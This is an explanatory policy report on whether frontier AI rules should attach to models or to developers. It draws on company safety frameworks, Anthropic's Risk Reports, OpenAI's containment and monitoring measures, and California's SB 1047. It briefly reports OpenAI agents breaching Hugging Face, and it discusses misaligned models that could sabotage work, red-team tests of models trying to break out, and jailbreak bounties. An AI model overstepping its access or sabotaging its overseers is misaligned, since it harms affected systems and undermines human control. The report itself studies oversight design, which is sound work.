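# Regulating Frontier AI by Model or by Developer

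## What a rule can attach to: a model, a system or a company

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, bills and voluntary commitments that cover the most capable general-purpose AI and the few companies that build it. It mostly addresses severe harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine such texts as they stood in June 2026. Six are bills or laws from American states, and all six cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control.

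The drafters of an AI rule have to decide what it applies to, which is called the unit of regulation. The unit can be a single AI model, a system built from models, a particular use of AI, or the company that develops the AI. The first company policies and the first bills mostly applied to models, and whether that was the right choice is now in dispute.

Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops early in the debate, distinguished two meanings of "frontier". It can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group whose membership changes as the field advances. Or it can refer to any model above some level of risk, a group that keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of the first meaning, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems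 whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and instructions for computing with them. A hypothetical company, Pellworth, has a main model, P-1, that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the weights. Pellworth runs P-1 over an enormous collection of writing and computer code, adjusts the weights slightly after each portion, and then adds further rounds that reward good answers. Inference is running the trained model, as when a customer asks P-1 to summarise a contract.

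Both activities use computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.3. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Pellworth, for example, used 2 × 10^26 of them to train P-1. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mistakenly spell out FLOPs as operations "per second", as does CSIS, but the legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations, however long they take. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A cluster a hundred times slower needs a little over three years, but the training compute is the same.

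Inference compute is the computing used each time a trained model runs. Pellworth can let P-1 work on a mathematical problem for two seconds or for an hour. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that newer models reliably do better on many tasks when they have longer to work, even with no further training.

The software around a model also matters. This scaffold, or harness, supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Pellworth's scaffold might let P-1 open files, run the code it has written and try again when the code fails. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared four scaffolds around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent works through a series of levels. One scaffold asked the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and then to carry on. It used more computing than the plain version in every comparison, and within each configuration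 the four scaffolds ranked in the same order by average score as by average cost. The extra computing may not have caused the better scores, since an agent that gets further has more levels to work on and so uses more. Even so, a scaffold can change how much inference takes place, and when, without changing the model.

A system is one or more models together with their scaffold and the computing that runs them. Pellworth's customer-service product is a system in which a small, cheap model sorts the incoming questions and P-1 answers the hard ones. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. When asked to repair a fault on a website, Pellworth's agent reads the error logs, edits the code, tests the change and publishes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026)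 distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act, which directly affects their surroundings and the other systems they connect to.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes an agent's configuration at step t as the pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. The agent's behaviour depends on both. Pellworth could therefore change what its agent does by rewriting Σ alone, and under a rule based only on how much computing went into θ, the agent would count as unchanged.

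Brundage and colleagues define a developer as a company that trains frontier models from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of existing ones, for instance through further training or by adding tool use. They count a system as deployed once people inside or outside the company can put it to direct, economically relevant use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. That model has no customers or release date, so a rule that takes effect at release would never apply.

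### Trigger, object and occasion

After vetoing a frontier AI bill in 2024, California's governor commissioned a study of what such policy should look like. In the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues describe the design problem, to a first approximation, as working out which entities must comply with which obligations. That covers two questions, and timing adds another:

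- What brings a firm under the rule? This is the trigger.
- What is the required action about? This is the object of the duty.
- When does the duty fall due? This is the occasion.

The trigger is usually a threshold, a fixed value of some quantity, and the rule applies to whoever exceeds it. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate quantities into four families: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; what a model cost to make; how the model performs, for instance at finding software vulnerabilities; and impact, such as the number of commercial users. They put training compute under cost, while Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a property of the model. These labels differ, but training compute is a model-level trigger under either one, because a regulator would measure it one model at a time. Drafters can also combine several elements in one definition. The Institute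 for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) considers technical inputs, measures of capability and the context of deployment as possible elements.

Firms adjust their behavior to what triggers a rule. Toner and Fist point to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer with a strong reason to stay below a threshold could likewise find creative ways to count whatever the threshold measures.

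A rule's object is a separate matter. If Pellworth has to test whether P-1 can find holes in banking software, the object is one model. If it has to vet the employees who can copy P-1's weights, the object is the company's security, and the same vetting would protect every other model on its servers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system or organization from one component examined in isolation. A test of P-1 can be sound and still not show whether Pellworth is secure.

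The release of a new model is the obvious occasion for applying a rule, but there are others. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving things, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals and return after particular events, such as a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the interface customers use to reach a model.

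Trigger and occasion constrain each other because some facts become known later than others. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can measure capabilities only once the model exists, and impact only after people have started using it. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a threshold can be assessed its "determination time". They conclude that a law can hardly expect a developer to handle its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after deployment that the law applies. A trigger based on user numbers may therefore be an excellent guide to importance but useless for a duty that applies during training.

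Three invented rules, all of them applicable to Pellworth, show how the answers combine.

| Invented rule | Trigger | Object | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report for each new model | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | The capabilities of that model | Before the model's release |
| Yearly audit | Spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The safety and security practices of the whole company | Once a year |
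| Security plan | Having trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP | The security of the whole company | Within ninety days of finishing that model |

The test report is a model-level rule because its trigger and its object are both a particular model. An entity-level rule has the organization that develops the models as its trigger, its object or both. The audit is purely entity-level because the company is both trigger and object. The security plan is a hybrid, since a model triggers it but it covers everything the company does to keep its secrets and machines safe. A rule could also do the reverse, for example by requiring every firm above a certain revenue to test each of its models.

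So the two labels mark the ends of a range, and rules at different points along it respond differently as circumstances change. In the year Pellworth finishes P-1, it spends $3 billion, and all three rules apply. The next year it trains nothing large and spends the same amount combining forty small models into an agent. It owes no test report, because no new model has crossed the threshold, but the audit requirement still applies. The security plan also remains in force if the drafters meant it to be a standing duty, because Pellworth is still a company that has trained a large model. A start-up that trains one large model on $200 million of rented computing, and spends little else, would owe the report and the plan but would not be audited.

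If the spending test replaced the security plan's current trigger, the plan itself could stay the same, but the companies required to write one would change. The start-up would no longer be covered, and a big spender that has only ever trained small models would be. Disputes about the trigger are therefore separate from disputes about the object, although people who argue about "regulating models" or "regulating companies" often treat them as the same.

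Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the developer, such as its annual spending, but they regard a statute with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties as a possible intermediate step. In their view, it would secure many of the benefits of regulating the company while keeping some weaknesses of a model-based trigger. The California study by Bommasani and colleagues cautions against generic developer-level thresholds, because a small firm can build a highly influential model while a giant in another industry may only be trying AI out. The Institute for Law & AI, in comments of April 2025, also preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones. But the California study also discusses whistleblower protections at length, and these govern how a company treats its workers. Its doubts about company-level triggers evidently did not extend to rules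 about a company's conduct.

A single trigger can also combine facts about a model and a company. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places some of its duties on a "large frontier developer". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines this as a firm that meets both of two conditions: it has trained a frontier model, and it and its affiliates together had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

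A third option, use-based regulation, attaches duties to what people do with AI. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with AI might have to assess the effect on applicants, whichever company built the model. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act took this approach by organizing its risk categories around an AI system's intended purpose.

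### The question in dispute

There is a fair amount of agreement on what developers should do. CSIS found four measures in all nine texts: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its AI. The texts differ on scope, including which firms and which models they cover. The shared measures also apply at different levels. The framework is a company's document, while the risk assessment, as CSIS describes it, concerns what a specific model might do once deployed.

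Duties that attach to single models may miss too many risks. Some risks come from systems that combine many models, or from agents whose abilities depend heavily on their scaffold. Others come from how a company trains, secures and uses its models before anyone outside has seen them. If model-level rules can't address these risks, legislators could make the developer the trigger for duties, the object of those duties, or both, and each change needs its own justification.

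Nine cases follow. The companies' own safety frameworks, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the EU AI Act show how much rules built around the model can cover. The spread of multi-model systems and the agent incidents of 2026 challenge those rules, and the Carnegie Endowment's paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan proposes a detailed alternative. Banking, medicines and aviation are included because their regulators faced the same choice long ago and did not all decide it the same way. The enacted state laws and the federal proposals of 2026 show how American legislators have addressed the question so far.

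## The developers' own safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Both companies acted voluntarily. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first such framework and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. According to GovAI, the frameworks also became a foundation for later law in California, New York and the European Union, so the unit these companies chose for their own use has mattered for regulation too.

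### Evaluating one model at a time

Under the early frameworks, each model goes through the same steps. Suppose Pellworth has just trained P-1. It first evaluates the model, for example by testing whether P-1 would give real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree trying to make a biological weapon. It then compares the result with a capability threshold, which is a written description of an ability that would make the present precautions inadequate. If P-1 falls short of the threshold, Pellworth keeps those precautions. If P-1 reaches it, Pellworth must apply stronger safeguards, and it cannot release the model or, in some cases, train it further until they are in place.

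Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, had a security standard to address theft of the weights and a deployment standard to address misuse by customers. In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the deployment measures it planned in October 2024. It would control who had access, filter questions and answers in real time, monitor conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

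Timing was a difficulty from the start, because a test shows only what the testers manage to draw out of a model, and the model may improve later through further training or a better scaffold. To address this, the first RSP required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations every three months and to keep a sixfold margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) between the model it tested and the threshold.

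After a year, Anthropic reviewed its record and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter cycle had led its teams to favour frequent testing over good testing. It also dropped the fixed margin, because the science of evaluation couldn't yet support one. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

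OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is probably the clearest recent case of the original logic, because the model's own capabilities triggered safeguards for its launch. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model met its framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, and Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes the threshold as theoretical until then. OpenAI made it harder to get harmful cyber help from Astra, said it would watch for signs that the model had broken through its safeguards, and planned to offer it to a limited group first. It accepted that the extra measures might sometimes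 interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic had more trouble with a threshold for models that speed up AI research itself. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after publishing the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

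### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has amended it four times since, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Both lists use the same four thresholds. The first two cover help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with new ones. The third covers AI that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that could carry out sabotage if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend. The fourth covers automated research and development (R&D). For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety. It had found fixed lists of controls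 for future capabilities too rigid.

The policy relies heavily on two new kinds of document. The first is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly deployed model, as well as any model in internal use that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models in earlier reports. It must always include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

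For each of these models, Anthropic sets out the threats it considered, its test results and the safeguards in place. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report also covers the company's own conduct. Anthropic has to discuss where its practice departed from the previous report, how it decided to use new models internally between reports, and which of its published goals it missed.

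Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 has sections on review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use and security of the weights. Anthropic argues that misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through external use. This claim doesn't cover customers who deliberately misuse a model. If Anthropic is right, a rule about misalignment that applied only from release would miss the earlier period of internal use, when the risk is greater.

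Single models can still trigger a duty to publish an analysis between reports. Anthropic must publish one when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The second duty doesn't depend on a release, although Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin.

The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments, and says it will strive not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat all the participants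 in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was specific and Anthropic reported the result, but the company also wrote the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

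### Who reviews the reports

Experts at Anthropic draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve it and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' AI already creates.

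Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated R&D threshold, and the public version also omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer receives a version of the report with almost nothing removed.

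METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used extensive non-public data to examine the August report's section on automated R&D. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have found the second judgement difficult to reach.

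Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the company had redacted a lot of METR's latest work and that this made it harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster too. The second reason complicates any scheme of public reporting, because the information outsiders most need to judge the risk might also increase it if published.

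### A threshold for the pace of research

Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do. Under Anthropic's current policy, the automated R&D threshold can also be met by a change in the speed of progress. The company will consider it met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
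- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The acceleration test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would lead to still faster acceleration.

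Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective compute ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate of progress, while one that achieved an 18-fold increase would be well short.

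Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity, because doubling the input may not double progress. In July it considered a case in which AI greatly helps research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. In the same revision, Anthropic conceded that the threshold had been hard to apply.

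By November Anthropic had concluded that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company explained that it had reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not from observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

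This changes the trigger from a property of one model to the pace of a whole research organisation, but the rest of the policy has not been fully updated to match. Compulsory outside review still depends on a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. If Anthropic as a company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that the duty does not yet apply. Someone could equally argue that the November determination was meant to trigger the duty. The wording allows both readings, and Anthropic itself interprets the policy.

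### Duties about models and duties about the company

The table sorts the main commitments in version 3.4 by their object.

| Commitment | Section | Object | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report evaluations, behaviour and safeguards | 3.3 | Each model in the Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Analyse a significantly more capable or riskier model | 3.1 | One model | Public deployment, or within 30 days of a finding about an internal model |
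| Explain decisions to deploy models internally | 3.3 | The company's decisions about particular models | The next Risk Report |
| Keep at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls | 1 | Models with the relevant weapons capabilities, and the company's security around them | Continuous |
| Log critical development work and search it for insider threats | 1 | The company | Planned for the automated R&D threshold |
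| Maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer | 4(1) | The company | Continuous |
| Inform the board and the Trust | 3.4(4), 4(2) | The company | After each report, with regular briefings for the Trust |
| Investigate staff reports of breaches and protect those who make them | 4(4) | The company | Whenever a report arrives, with quarterly updates to the board |
| Leave staff free to raise safety concerns in public | 4(5) | The company | Continuous |
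| Commission an outside check on procedures | 4(7) | The company | About once a year |

The governance commitments in section 4 would make just as much sense if Anthropic were not preparing a new model. Employees can report a breach anonymously, and at least one person who receives such reports must be an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's line of command. If a report concerns that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The annual outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether it made its models safe.

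Commitments on security are less definite. In October 2024, Anthropic described the security controls it planned but labelled the descriptions non-binding. The controls would protect everything on its servers. Several people would have to authorise access to model weights, access would be temporary, and fake weights would bait intruders. The company would also restrict who could see its training techniques, which are valuable to a competitor even without the weights.

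Insiders are a particular gap in these frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, having previously excluded only those working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons risk at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. But version 3.4 of its framework recommends that, at the automated R&D threshold, developers across the industry show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises less than this. At that threshold, it plans to log and analyse all critical development work, which would help to detect an insider.

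OpenAI's arrangements are harder to classify because they are spread over several documents. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is built around tracked categories of capability, so the trigger is largely what a model can do. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the prominence this version gives to misalignment during internal deployment, but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI specifies no level of assurance for the safeguards, which leaves little to hold the company to.

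OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent additional computing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model inside closed environments, internal deployment, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it has cut off internet access for the machines on which it trains frontier models. To test the barriers, it regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

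These measures apply to both the model and the developer. The review covers one model, whereas the barriers around the research machines are part of the company's infrastructure and would contain any model that runs there. Oversight is less definite, since the post says only that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

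OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In September 2026 it proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run, which would make the run the unit of assessment. Before the run, the developer can't measure the model's capabilities, but it can describe the machines, barriers and monitoring, and the conditions under which it would stop. Such a safety case would apply to a model that the company never releases and to one that behaves dangerously halfway through training. It would do much less about an agent built from existing models, because that requires no new run.

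### The companies can rewrite their own rules

Company-level duties already exist on paper, and Anthropic's are detailed. But a company's adoption of such duties does not by itself give any outside body the power to enforce them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

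Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Since July, Anthropic has only had to share the fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance would have seen them. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

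The most disputed change in version 3.0 is the replacement of the pledge to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their precautions. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

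Under its earlier pledge, Anthropic would stop work if its own model posed a danger. To decide whether to stop, the company now also needs to know a good deal about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack that information.

Anthropic's main reason for revising its safety pledge is a collective-action problem. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about these constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but says its final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how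 other companies respond.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises that others had relied on and so made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has made the broader charge that leading developers weakened their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework partly supports this charge. The first version covered persuasion, with a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI removed the category because it judged that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this reason unconvincing.

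The collective-action argument has merit, but it is an argument against voluntary frameworks in general. If no company can reasonably bind itself while its rivals remain free, the most burdensome commitments are the least likely to survive as company policy. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in the RSP, where it says that third parties with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations.

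A company can still choose restraint without a pledge. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI in research on future models. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week delay proactive, not a response to a particular danger. He also called for stronger risk-assessment requirements that would cover the models companies use internally. The pause is arguably a bigger step than any version 3.0 required of Anthropic at the time, and the company can end it at any time.

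OpenAI and Anthropic now document their legal obligations separately from their voluntary commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate documents. A company can therefore drop a voluntary commitment without revising its compliance documents, unless the law also requires that commitment.

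## California's SB 1047 and the training-compute threshold

In 2024 California's legislators tried to make safety commitments of this kind compulsory. They passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, on 29 August, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, but the governor vetoed it a month later. The bill's main threshold, 10^26 operations of training compute, also appears in later laws from California, New York and Illinois, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

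### Which models the bill covered

The final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set two tests for a "covered model". Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

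The dollar test was the stricter of the two. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices. At that price, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. Pellworth's P-1, at 2 × 10^26 operations and $140 million, would meet both tests.

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Suppose Pellworth publishes P-1's weights and another firm fine-tunes them with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $28 million. That firm would have a developer's duties for the new model. If it used half as many operations, the result would be a "derivative" of P-1, and Pellworth's safeguards would have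 to account for such derivatives.

The bill also treated a copy combined with other software as a derivative, so putting P-1 in a scaffold would not have exempted it. But read literally, the fine-tuning clauses did not cover any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million, which was probably a drafting error.

From 2027, a state agency would have reset both compute figures every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. A spring 2024 draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, also let a model qualify based on what one could reasonably expect of it, but the final bill dropped this test.

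### What developers would have owed

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. It also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and put senior staff in charge of following it.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could neither use nor release the model. These duties covered internal deployment, so the trading model that Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine would have needed an assessment before its first trade.

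The developer also had to commission an independent audit every year from 2026, file an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for repeat violations. For P-1, the maximum would be $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a repeat violation.

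SB 1047 was therefore a hybrid rule. Almost all of its requirements applied only if a company developed a covered model, but many of them concerned the company itself, and auditors had to examine its internal controls as well as its compliance. The whistleblower clause was broader and protected employees who reported a serious danger from any model, covered or not.

### The governor's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should act before a catastrophe and that developers needed safety protocols. He objected mainly that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict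 standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

The point about small models is a fair objection to using compute as a measure of danger. The point about settings supports regulating uses, but it applies less well to the harms this bill covers, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need a model that a hospital or bank has deployed. Newsom neither proposed regulating the developer as an organisation nor ruled it out in his message.

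### The origin of 10^26

The figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Federal Register (2023) published in November. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing powerful models to report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The Secretary was to define which models were covered. Until then, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

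SB 1047 kept the general compute threshold but dropped the lower one for biological models. The omission is relevant to Newsom's complaint because the lower threshold was meant to cover small, specialised models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower threshold made sense, because the link between compute and capability is less well established for biological tools, and data quality matters more.

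By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The executive order's threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody could yet test. Maldonado argues that the threshold has no strong technical basis. The order is now defunct, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* records, but its threshold has outlasted it. The figure was a provisional way to decide who should file reports, yet SB 1047 used it to decide who needed auditors and a shutdown mechanism.

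### Estimating a model's training compute

A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

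Suppose P-1 has a trillion parameters and Pellworth trains it on 33 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B. Since that model has 405 billion parameters, this implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that size.

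Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, ten thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10^26. A cloud provider can make this calculation without seeing the model or its data, which gives a regulator a way to check a developer's claim.

People who have neither set of figures estimate compute less accurately. Epoch AI has to infer the compute of many models from their benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range with the threshold in the middle.

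### The case for compute as a filter
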